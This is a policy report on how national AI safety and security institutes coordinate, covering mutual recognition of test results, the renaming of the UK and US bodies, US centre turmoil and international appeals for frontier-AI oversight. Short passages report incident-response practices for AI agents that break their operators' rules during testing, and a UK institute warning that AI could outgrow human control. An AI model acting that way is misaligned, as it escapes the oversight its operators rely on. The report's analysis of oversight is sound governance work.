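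The saving today would probably be much smaller, because few of the ten members are known to test unreleased models. Repeating a test also has benefits. If two institutes each have an independent 60% chance of finding a dangerous flaw, there is an 84% chance that at least one of them finds it. If the second institute accepts the first one's result instead of testing, the chance stays at 60%. Repeating a test can also expose a mistake, as it did with Singapore's first maths score in the 2024 pilot. *Safer together* itself warns that relying too heavily on a partner could be harmful if a political dispute ended the cooperation.

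Recognizing another institute's results is most attractive to institutes that cannot get a model or run it themselves. But they would have to trust that the foreign testers had examined the right version, tried hard enough to bring out its abilities and reported problems the testers' own government would have preferred to hide. The guidance helps with the first two by telling testers what to record, but it can do little to ensure that they report such problems.

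Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, favour recognising testers through accreditation. Many countries have accreditation bodies that check whether laboratories are competent, and these bodies accept one another's decisions through international networks. Extending the networks to AI would let a Japanese official rely on a French laboratory without inspecting it. The accreditation body would still need an agreed standard to check the laboratory against, and NIST considers this area scientifically immature.

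Governments also have little independent testing to recognise. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions on evaluation in laws, policies and guidelines. Ninety provide for self-assessment and only 30 for assessment by an independent third party, with some providing for both. Governments often name the same kinds of test but don't state the same thresholds, so a model could pass a safety test in one country with a result that another would reject. Dubai's international financial centre has the most explicit system of outside certification in the sample, built on its data protection commissioner's existing powers.

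The World Internet Conference found a similar result in a different sample. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for recognising certificates, resolving disputes and enforcing rules across borders.

### When only one side's result has legal effect

*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) suggested that the UK institute and the EU AI Office recognise each other's evaluation results. At the time, the UK institute had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office none, so only the AI Office would have had results to recognise. The paper also recommended keeping evaluations separate when they need sensitive information or special access to a model, which would exclude most pre-release tests.

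The harder problem is that the EU's AI Office is a regulator. Suppose the UK institute finds that a model's safeguards are adequate. In Britain this finding is advice, and the government can later change its mind. If the AI Office had to accept the finding, the developer could use it to show compliance with the AI Act. British testers, who answer to a government outside the EU, would in effect be making a decision under EU law. Britain could accept an EU finding more easily, because the finding would create no rights or duties there.

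If Europe accepted every member institute's approval, a developer could choose the institute it expected to be most lenient. If the Commission used an unfavourable British test result against a developer, the developer would want to see the private test questions behind it.

The AI Office could instead accept British data but draw its own conclusions. This would save much of the testing while leaving the legal judgement in Brussels. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible and valid both within the test and outside it, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science already cites this requirement in its guidance. A British test that followed the guidance would not automatically satisfy the code, but it would be easier for the AI Office to check.

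Negotiations over cyber security suggest that mutual recognition of AI test results could take a long time. In August 2025 the EU and the United States committed to negotiating mutual recognition for cyber security. Ten months later DIGITALEUROPE (2026), an industry association, was still calling for a first stage limited to clearly defined product categories and agreed requirements. Cyber security products have established laboratories and test methods, which frontier AI largely lacks.

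### The Common Criteria

The closest working precedent is the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. A manufacturer states what its product is supposed to protect against. A licensed laboratory tests those claims, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Under an arrangement that began in 1998, the other members accept the certificate without repeating the evaluation.

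The standard has seven assurance levels, according to the EU regulation that Lexaris reproduces. A higher level means that the laboratory examined the product more thoroughly, not necessarily that the product is more secure. Common Criteria's *Certified Products* states that members recognise levels 1 and 2 in general, and up to level 4 only for products that meet a collaborative protection profile. This is a detailed set of requirements and tests that an international technical group has written for one type of product.

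Suppose a Swedish laboratory evaluates a smart card at level 5, and no collaborative profile covers it. Under the worldwide arrangement, other countries recognise the certificate only up to level 2. A foreign government that wants more assurance must make a separate agreement or examine the card again. Members recognised certificates up to level 4 more generally until 2014, when they narrowed the rule to make results more comparable. They had concluded after sixteen years that recognising higher levels required detailed common tests for each product type.

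Not all Common Criteria members have to issue certificates. Cyprus joined in August 2025 as a country that only accepts them, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*, and Britain, a founding member, stopped issuing them in 2019. The same option would suit a network in which some AI safety institutes cannot run large models. Kenya's institute could use recognised results without buying the computers needed to produce them, though it would have little say in how other institutes tested.

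European law has also changed the system by replacing the EU's national schemes with a single EU scheme. Since March 2026, the national schemes can no longer issue new certificates of their own, according to *One year of EUCC* by atsec, a company that certifies products. An EU scheme for AI evaluations could replace national certificates in the same way.

A frontier model is harder to certify than a firewall. A firewall's job is limited enough that its maker can list the threats it should stop, but a general-purpose model can do things its developer never listed, and new tools or prompts may bring out abilities that the original testers missed. Developers also update models often, while a Common Criteria certificate applies to a particular version of a product. A developer might replace that version before several governments have accepted its certificate.

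Institutes could most realistically recognise each other's results on narrow claims, such as a released model's score on an agreed set of questions with a fixed number of attempts. They could check such a score by repeating a sample of the tests. Recognising a general statement that a model is safe would be much harder, because the institutes have not agreed on what that means, and the Common Criteria do not support such a general claim even for simpler products such as firewalls.

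## What changes when governments and mandates change

Institutes may need years to develop common methods, but a new government can change an institute's purpose with one announcement. In 2025 the UK institute, the US centre and the Network all dropped "safety" from their names. They continued to test frontier models or compare ways to test them, but some of their other work ended or moved elsewhere.

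### Britain: from safety to security

Rishi Sunak's government founded the UK institute in November 2023 to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from unexpected advances in AI (*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*). The government also promised technical tools for regulators, such as a way to check a model's training data for bias (*Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*).

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept the name AI Safety Institute for seven months. On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would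 not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office.

Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said it had focused on security from the start. They were largely right about model testing, but The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that the institute had also covered AI's wider effects on society. Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, that his department would deal with bias through other programmes. Andy Burnham broke up that department seventeen months later, and the Cabinet Office did not mention the work on bias when it listed where the department's functions would go.

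Kyle kept another part of the original remit. He wrote to Onwurah that danger might come from AI models themselves and not only from people who misuse them. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere, whether or not their weights were public. The mission now stated on the institute's government web page, to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", is hardly narrower than the mission of 2023.

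Kyle said the institute was renamed because the public expected such a body to work on security and because models had become more capable in areas that matter to national security. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* offered a more political explanation. Britain had declined to sign a declaration on ethical AI at the Paris summit that same week, and Computing saw both decisions as signs that the government, like the United States, wanted growth with little regulation. This may explain the change of language, but the institute kept testing models and later received more money.

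### The United States: from safety to standards

The American change came on 3 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a new Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". That evening he described the centre as a place where people would go voluntarily to work on standards, according to Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The network also reported that President Trump was closing the old institute, whereas FedScoop expected the old institute's main role to stay "more or less the same".

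FedScoop's account was more accurate. The centre stayed in NIST, still tested models with developers' consent, and continued to lead TRAINS, the group of federal agencies that tests models for national security risks. Even the emphasis on American power was partly inherited from the Biden administration. When that administration created TRAINS in November 2024, NIST wrote that the group would help maintain American leadership in AI and prevent adversaries from misusing American innovation.

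But Gina Raimondo, Lutnick's predecessor, had also called safe AI a matter of public safety. Lutnick told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks", and added assessments of rival countries' AI and of international competition to its work. He also told it to resist foreign regulation and help secure American dominance of standards. The instruction on regulation probably mattered most to other institutes, because it asked the same people who compare testing methods with them to resist some of their governments' rules.

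In May 2026 NIST also removed "safety" from the name of its AI consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, one of the consortium's six new working groups would study bias in generative AI, a subject the UK institute had given up. The centre's third name followed a general order from Trump to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications, so it is weak evidence about the centre's own mandate.

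### The Network: from safety to measurement

The Network began with work on synthetic content, testing and risk assessment. The announcement of 8 December 2025 emphasised testing and evaluation methods, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The Network's main publications since then have been about evaluation, and synthetic content seems to have dropped out of its programme.

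The members may also have found "measurement" easier to agree on. The UK and the US had both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, and the US centre hosted the meeting where the members agreed to the change.

| Body | Stopped or shrank | Continued | Began or grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Work on bias | Tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards; research on loss of control | Work on crime; closer ties with security agencies |
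| US centre | Part in joint tests; published assessments, from June 2026 | Voluntary tests of models; leadership of TRAINS | Assessments of foreign AI; resistance to foreign regulation |
| Network | Work on synthetic content, apparently | Regular meetings; comparison of test methods | Joint guidance on evaluation |

### The US centre in 2026

Three people headed the US centre between April and July 2026. The White House removed the first, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reported that this was partly because the administration disliked Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. The department expected to name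 a permanent director within weeks, but had not done so by November.

Frequent changes of director do not necessarily weaken an institute. The UK institute also had three directors in about a year (Oliver Ilott, Adam Beaumont and Henry de Zoete), but Ilott left for a more senior post in the same ministry, and no minister is known to have forced any of them out.

The US centre also became less open. In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, Transformer reported. In August Congress began asking why, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

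In October the centre, the NSA and the agency that protects civilian networks issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents break their operators' rules during training or testing. The practices include shutting down the unwanted behaviour, confirming containment before an agent resumes work, and notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The Associated Press therefore went too far when it wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

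The same month, Scale AI released DualChem, the chemistry test it had developed with the centre. The roughly 30 models Scale tested answered about half the questions correctly on average. FedScoop reported that the models usually answered even when they recognised that the information could be used for harm. These results came from a company, however, and the centre's own public findings on particular models disappeared.

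When the centre published its assessments, officials at other institutes, such as Japan's or Kenya's, could read them without asking permission. Now they must request the findings privately, and the developer's contract or American secrecy rules may prevent the centre from sharing them.

Meanwhile the centre's access to models grew, and by May 2026 it had testing agreements with five developers. According to NIST, the three it signed that month also allow tests in classified settings. Axios described the three agreements as a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails.

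Access to models gave the centre little influence over policy. For example, it played only a minor part in the June export controls. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed the planned move on problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

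Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closer ties to Trump could bring the centre more attention and money. In April, two months before the export controls, Lutnick reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre, but its tests still seem to have had little effect on the decision about those controls.

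The plan could also complicate work with Britain. If it goes ahead, the UK institute's closest American colleagues will answer partly to Cairncross, whose office reportedly made the September request to withhold new models from British testers.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary but "morally binding", according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). Each company is expected to monitor its models internally, commission independent assessments, and set up a board committee to receive the audit reports and make sure managers fix any problems.

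Published accounts of the accord give the US centre no role, as either auditor or recipient of the audits. In early November the administration had yet to say how it would monitor the companies. Some of the related work went to the White House task force under Jay Clayton, which is to examine standards and how AI companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The centre has a role in the separate framework for testing models before release, and Transformer reported in July that the centre was expected to be "crucial" to the voluntary standards then under discussion.

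If private auditors do much of the testing under the accord, foreign institutes may have to ask them for findings the centre lacks. An auditor works for the developer that hired it and would normally need that developer's permission to share anything. The published terms do not mention foreign governments.

### How much placement explains

The US centre stayed in NIST under both President Biden and President Trump but behaved differently abroad, so its place in government cannot explain the change. In November 2024 it chaired the Network and helped lead the first joint test. By July 2025 it had instructions to resist foreign regulation, and it took no part in the largest joint test.

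Britain, by contrast, moved its institute to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 but changed little about its work abroad. The institute coordinated the Network before and after the move, and Britain kept making similar agreements with its allies. Matt Clifford, a former government AI adviser, had called the break-up of the science ministry "a big mistake", and industry estimates suggested that it could cause a six-month delay, according to Raconteur. The institute's public work shows little sign of such a delay, though by December less than five months had passed since the move.

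Legal powers do not explain the difference in influence either, since neither institute can compel a developer to do anything. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He cited a letter in which the UK institute said it believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to control it. The institute found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be enough for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

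Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI and said he would seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and Britain is offering its expertise to other countries. The letter probably strengthened an existing policy, since Burnham had already called for common global standards in September. Even so, no comparable American policy is known to be based on the US centre's findings.

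Burnham also asked the UK institute to publish its letter, while the American administration had stopped the US centre from publishing its assessments. Publication depended on political leaders in both countries, and neither institute appears to have a legal right to publish against its government's wishes.

Being close to a leader probably helps an institute at home. Jade Leung was the UK institute's technology chief and the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026, when she stepped back from both full-time roles for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She stayed on as vice-chair and as an adviser to the AI taskforce. The institute was still briefing Burnham two months later, so its influence did not depend entirely on her holding both jobs. But a prime minister who doubted the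 risks could ignore the same briefings.

### Politics, rivalry, developers and money

Political aims best explain the timing of the American change. Lutnick announced it within five months of Trump's return to office and presented it as a break with regulation. Trump has since dismissed international guardrails, writing in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Burns's removal also looks political, if the reports about Anthropic are right.

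A change of government does not always have this effect. Britain's institute kept its name and remit for months after Labour replaced the Conservatives, and gained status under Burnham. In the United States, the same administration that dropped "safety" from its institute's name in 2025 expanded model testing in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. New evidence of danger can therefore change a government's aims without an election.

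Commercial rivalry is the most obvious reason for Lutnick's instructions on foreign regulation and standards. Britain had commercial aims too, and on the day it renamed its institute it announced a partnership with Anthropic to promote economic growth. Rivalry would be a good explanation for friction between the US centre and the EU AI Office, which can fine American companies. It is a less convincing reason to keep models from the UK institute, which sells no competing product and helps American developers find weaknesses. Security, or a wish to control who sees the models first, explains that decision better.

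The US centre also supplied the draft that much of the Network's guidance was based on. This was useful cooperation, but it also served the American aim of leading on standards, so it is impossible to tell from such work whether cooperation or leadership was the stronger motive.

American decisions have such large effects abroad because most leading AI developers are American. All five companies with testing agreements are American or, like London-based Google DeepMind, belong to an American group. The White House could interrupt British testing with a request to two companies, while Britain had no similar way to interrupt American testing. But most leading developers were already American in 2024, when the United States was helping to build the Network. Their location made it possible for Washington to obstruct coordination, which it did because of political aims or security fears.

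Unequal funding also explains only part of the problem. The UK institute has about six times as much money as the US centre, which may help it find more weaknesses in models, and an institute with few staff might have to skip a joint test. But Congress has kept the centre's funding flat since fiscal 2024, and on that budget the centre hosted the Network's first meeting and helped lead its first test. More money would probably not have given it much more say in June 2026 either, because it had already tested the restricted model and officials could have used its results.

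### Whether a firmer legal basis would help

Structure could still be decisive if the feature that matters is how easily a government can redirect an institute, rather than the institute's placement. No law sets out the US centre's tasks, so Lutnick could rewrite them without a vote in Congress. Transformer argued that putting the centre into law would protect it from political pressure and help it attract staff.

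On 25 June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, that would do this, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Tony Rost's comparison of six ways of governing AI offers some support for the general idea. Rost found that good design seemed to matter more for institutions' ability to keep working under stress than for their legitimacy. But Rost was the only person who rated the six cases, and warned that they could not establish causes.

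The reply is persuasive about the speed of the American change but explains much less about its direction, because Britain's institute has an equally weak legal basis. Kyle changed its remit in a speech and Burnham moved it in a day, yet it has kept most of its work and gained influence. Weak legal footing let both governments change their institutes as they liked, and the two governments had different aims.

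The protection would also depend on what the law required. If Congress only listed the centre's tasks, a president could still remove its director, keep its reports private or ignore its advice. A duty to publish assessments, with exceptions for dangerous details and trade secrets, would be more useful to foreign institutes. According to Transformer, Obernolte's bill would in effect let the centre continue its current work with more stability. If that work includes Lutnick's instruction to resist foreign regulation, the law could also make that instruction harder for a later government to change.

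## Proposals for closer coordination and wider agreement

Reformers disagree about where coordination fails. Some want Congress to strengthen the US centre, others want to give the Network staff and rules, and a growing group of governments wants to explore a new international institution. The easiest proposals to adopt need little more than the institutes' consent. The most ambitious would achieve little without Washington and Beijing, neither of which has joined them.

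### Strengthening the US centre

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee advanced in June 2026, would write the centre's tasks into law and raise its funding to $20 million. According to Transformer, some lawmakers wanted to add far more, but a House rule kept them below a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. The $20 million is twice what Congress gave the centre in fiscal 2026, but less than the $28 million the Trump administration has requested for fiscal 2027. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expected the centre to keep doing roughly what it does now, only "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

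A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, slightly more than the UK institute spends in a year. Jay Obernolte wrote it with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and put it in charge of licensing private auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's recommendations. The draft stalled because it would have overridden state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats could accept.

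Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. The new majority will probably be less willing to override state laws, but it could take up the larger budget or the licensing of auditors separately. President Trump would still have to sign any bill it passes.

The smaller bill also orders a study of moving the centre out of NIST. Some lawmakers have considered the Energy Department, the State Department or the Pentagon, because NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, which exists to promote economic growth and might put that ahead of safety. The Energy Department has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The State Department might be the most convenient location for foreign institutes to work with, since it already reviews international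 agreements. A move to the Energy Department or the Pentagon could put more of the centre's findings under secrecy rules. Any move would also disrupt a small staff, and the UK institute's transfer to the Cabinet Office changed little about its work abroad.

More money and a legal basis would make the centre a steadier partner. But none of the provisions Transformer described would give a foreign institute access to a model, or stop the White House from delaying that access.

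### A single contact for foreign institutes

A cheaper reform would be for each government to name one office to handle requests from foreign institutes. This would require perhaps one or two officials and no legislation. With such offices in place, British officials might have known whom to approach in September 2026.

In November, Britain and Norway set out plans to coordinate their work on AI. Each side named a ministry to lead this in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The UK institute and AI Norway, a Norwegian government body, plan to share what they know about testing and about the risks of advanced models, with the two national cyber security agencies involved. The statement creates no legal obligations.

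But Britain named its business department as its contact, while the institute belongs to the Cabinet Office. The choice makes sense for a statement that also covers chips, defence and research funding, and Kanishka Narayan, who signed it, works for both departments. However, a Norwegian tester with an urgent question about a model would face an extra step, so a contact inside the institute would be more useful.

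A contact office could be required to tell a foreign institute, within a few days, which office will decide on its request and when to expect an answer, even though it could not grant what its government refuses. British officials lacked even this information when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Scientists should also stay free to contact each other directly so that the office does not become a bottleneck.

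### Staff and rules for the Network

Two American think tanks published proposals for the Network just before its first meeting in November 2024. CSIS wanted the members to choose a few achievable projects, publish a research agenda and develop a common approach to testing. It suggested meeting about every six months. The Network has since met roughly every four months and issued joint guidance, so it has kept to this part of the plan better than might be expected of a body without a secretariat.

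CSIS also recommended research exchanges as a relatively cheap way to start. An institute that lends a tester abroad for six months pays for travel and housing on top of a salary it would have paid anyway. The visitor learns how the host runs its tests, including details that never appear in published reports. Several bilateral agreements mention exchanges, but the Network has no known programme of its own. Security rules are one obstacle. NIST employs only American citizens, so a British visitor would probably have to come as a guest and stay away from classified work. Exchanges between institutes that test only public models would be much easier to arrange.

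CSIS proposed that members who contribute more should have more say. It expected this to favour the United States and Britain, and advised Washington to earn the leading role instead of insisting on it. If contributions are measured by the joint tests, the rule now favours Singapore. Singapore and Britain each helped to lead all three exercises, and the United States only one, although the American draft on which the Network's guidance is based should also count. The rule gives members a reason to contribute more, but it would leave Kenya with little influence over tests that use its languages.

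*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed three classes of membership for the network. Core members would be countries with established institutes, and only they would vote. Countries just beginning work on AI safety would be associate members, who could join working groups and see some shared material. Companies, universities and international organisations could take part in particular projects as observers.

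These tiers would have suited the Network better at its founding than they do now. In 2024 Kenya and Australia had not yet said whether they would set up institutes, so they might have begun as associates. All ten members have now taken part as equals for two years, and demoting one would cause resentment for little benefit. The tiers could still help with newcomers such as Germany and India, because the Network could admit them to working groups before settling who votes on what.

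Under the same proposal, the institutes should choose subjects that are urgent, suit their technical skills, and benefit from several of them working together. Adan, Guest and Araujo thought safety frameworks met these criteria. These are documents in which companies set out what precautions they will take as their models become more capable. The institutes could study which precautions work, but would leave governments to decide how much risk is acceptable, because that is a question of values.

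Both this proposal and *Safer together*, the article based on The Future Society's report, called for a secretariat to organise meetings, keep records and help working groups.

| Who would run the secretariat | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| British and American officials permanently, with one to three others in rotation | Draws on the most experienced institutes | A change of policy in either country could disrupt it |
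| Each member in turn | Shares influence and work | Priorities shift and records get lost |
| One country permanently | Continuity | The host may dominate |
| An international organisation, such as the OECD or the UN | Legitimacy, legal protection and steadier funding | Slow decisions, and less attention to the most advanced models |

The best argument for a secretariat is that the Network had no settled leadership in early 2025, and a host outside the national institutes would have kept the work going. The vacancy arose when an American director resigned, which also weakens the case for permanent American posts.

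A secretariat of five people would cost about $2.2 million a year if it spent as much per employee as the UK institute does. Split equally among the members, that is $220,000 each, or about 2% of what Congress gives the US centre. Adan, Guest and Araujo suggested that contributions might eventually depend on national income. This would help Kenya, but it would make the United States the largest payer and let Washington weaken the Network by withholding its share. The members would also have to decide whether France pays twice, once for itself and once through the EU. Voluntary contributions would be simpler at first.

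A small secretariat is worth its price, even though the Network has managed without one and its members could spend the money on testers. Somebody already does the administrative work, mostly at the British institute, and another reorganisation in London could interrupt it. But nobody should expect a secretariat to obtain models. Even the proposal advised against sharing unreleased models through the Network. Some members have weaker security, one is a regulator, and the Network cannot pressure a developer as the American government can.

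### Sharing the work more evenly

CSIS thought it too early in 2024 to assign each institute a speciality, but expected members to contribute according to their strengths. The institutes have since divided work among themselves without any formal decision. Singapore has led the tests of languages, leaks and fraud, while Britain has led the tests of hacking. This saves scarce staff but makes the institutes depend on one another.

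The members could limit this dependence by assigning a second institute to each subject to repeat part of the work. If Singapore ran 1,000 questions and Australia repeated 100 of them, the exercise would need only about a tenth more testing. In the 2024 pilot, repeating 100 of the maths problems would probably have revealed about six answers that Singapore's code had scored wrongly.

In their 2026 study of the joint tests, Adan and colleagues made the more demanding proposal that every participant should have direct access to the models and lead at least one strand of the exercise. They turned their ideas into conditions that outsiders can check, and applied those conditions to Kenya's part in the July 2025 tests of agents.

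| Condition | Kenya in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Leads at least one subject, including how to score it | Partly met: wrote fraud tasks but did not set the scoring |
| Has its own access to models and computing power | Not met: the tests ran on Singapore's platform |
| Has written access terms lasting several years | No published terms |
| Works with tasks that fit local risks and with automated judges that are reliable in its language | Partly met: local tasks, but unreliable judges in Kiswahili |
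| May publish separately and reuse the data and tools | Partly met: Kenyan co-authors, but no documented right to reuse |

The computing cost depends on the test. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan group, used only about 20 hours on advanced AI chips to study how much data speech recognition needs. A South African team tested models of African languages on its universities' computers and rented cloud services, without outside funding. Agents that work through long tasks cost more to test. Permanent expenses are harder to cover. None of the twelve African projects that Adan and colleagues examined had dedicated computers, a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years. Kenya's institute has the team and the mandate but, as far as the public record shows, no dedicated computers.

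If ten institutes each ran the tests on their own systems, some of the confusion of the first exercise would return, though common software would limit it. A bigger problem is that ten separate strands would stretch the smaller institutes and produce ten small tests. It would be more practical for the institutes to take turns leading, three or four at a time.

Kenya could begin by rerunning its own ten fraud tasks on a model with public weights. This would not require any developer's permission, so it fits the earlier advice against sharing unreleased models.

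### Reducing dependence on American models

None of these changes would have given the UK institute access to Mythos 5.1. GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* proposes a transatlantic forum for disputes of this kind. The think tank argues that more such conflicts will follow the June suspension of Anthropic's models. A forum would require little more than officials' time, and it might at least give allies warning of the next restriction. But the US government would have to attend and send someone with influence over the decision.

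Other researchers want middle powers, meaning influential countries other than the United States and China, to build their own frontier models. Uppsala University (2026) describes two bad choices for such countries. They can adopt foreign systems and accept that the supplier may withhold the best ones, or they can limit their use of AI and fall behind. It recommends that they instead pool computing power, energy, talent and data in a joint venture. The institutes of the participating countries could then test at least one frontier model without asking the US government.

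The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) considers this technically possible. It expects Europe and its partners to have enough computing power to produce a frontier model within a few years, but says that keeping up afterwards would probably take much more investment. It also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, but that figure includes people who left for American companies and might not want to return.

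Besides being expensive, a new developer would add to the competition that makes safety harder, and British testers would still be unable to examine an American model that Washington held back. Supporters can answer that a country with a strong model has something to offer in exchange for access. But building one could take years, and the institutes already depend on American models.

### The Call for Control and the Paris call

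On 21 September 2026, Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish president Alexander Stubb launched an appeal at the United Nations for stronger oversight of frontier models. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories. They are European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

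Later counts are higher because the appeal stayed open for others to endorse. Leaders from 31 countries joined an online follow-up meeting on 28 October, according to Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026), though those who attended did not necessarily sign the appeal.

The launch list includes half of the Network's members: Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore. The governments of Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and the United States did not sign. President Trump rejected worldwide AI regulation that month.

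The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified evaluators enough access. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make trusted evaluation available in every region. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds. UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea on the day of the launch, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

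The appeal did not commit its signatories to pay for anything. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it creates no agency, defines no thresholds and makes no test compulsory. A government can make testing mandatory only by passing a law, and most leading developers are outside the signatories' territory.

The German campaign group AlgorithmWatch objected that a world agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, wanted the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, with heavy fines for companies and prison sentences for executives, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He was right about speed, since the European Commission can already demand access to models under the AI Act without waiting for the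 UN. But governments can enforce current laws while negotiating a world agreement, and European enforcement would do little for Kenya or Singapore, which have no comparable power over American developers.

France tried a different approach on 9 November by including companies. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that six governments and ten companies backed the Paris call for AI safety and security. The governments were those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also named Japan and Microsoft. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments were not among the backers.

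The companies promised to permit some independent testing, give early warning of dangers and shut systems down when necessary. The signatories also plan a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, with sensitive details removed. This could help the institutes, which have not yet agreed on a template for their own reports. A small institute could use the collection to compare models it cannot test.

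The Paris call is voluntary too. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against its contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Journalists and governments can hold the companies to the promise they signed, but that promise would not help a foreign institute much if Washington told Anthropic or OpenAI to delay access.

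### Britain's plans for the G20

Britain did not sign the Call for Control, but Andy Burnham promised in his speech to the UN General Assembly that month that Britain would lead on a global agreement, as Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes. He may have withheld Britain's signature to avoid annoying Washington while the UK institute's access to new models was in doubt. Britain has since strengthened its ties with Norway, one of the Call's two initiators. In a November statement, the two countries said they would look for ways their initiatives can reinforce each other.

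Britain's main opportunity is its G20 presidency in 2027. Burnham said at the Paris meeting that he wanted AI at the forefront of the G20's discussions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

| | Network members taking part | United States and China | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Australia, Canada, EU, Kenya, Singapore | Neither signed | Did not sign |
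| Paris call, November 2026 | Canada, France and, according to Global News, Japan | Neither signed | Ten, mostly without naming tests or dates |
| G20 under Britain, 2027 | All except Kenya and Singapore | Both are members | Not members |

The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either country could block a text. Trump is unlikely to accept anything that resembles global regulation. He might accept common ways to test models or report incidents, since his administration promotes standards and its September accord with technology companies already calls for independent assessments.

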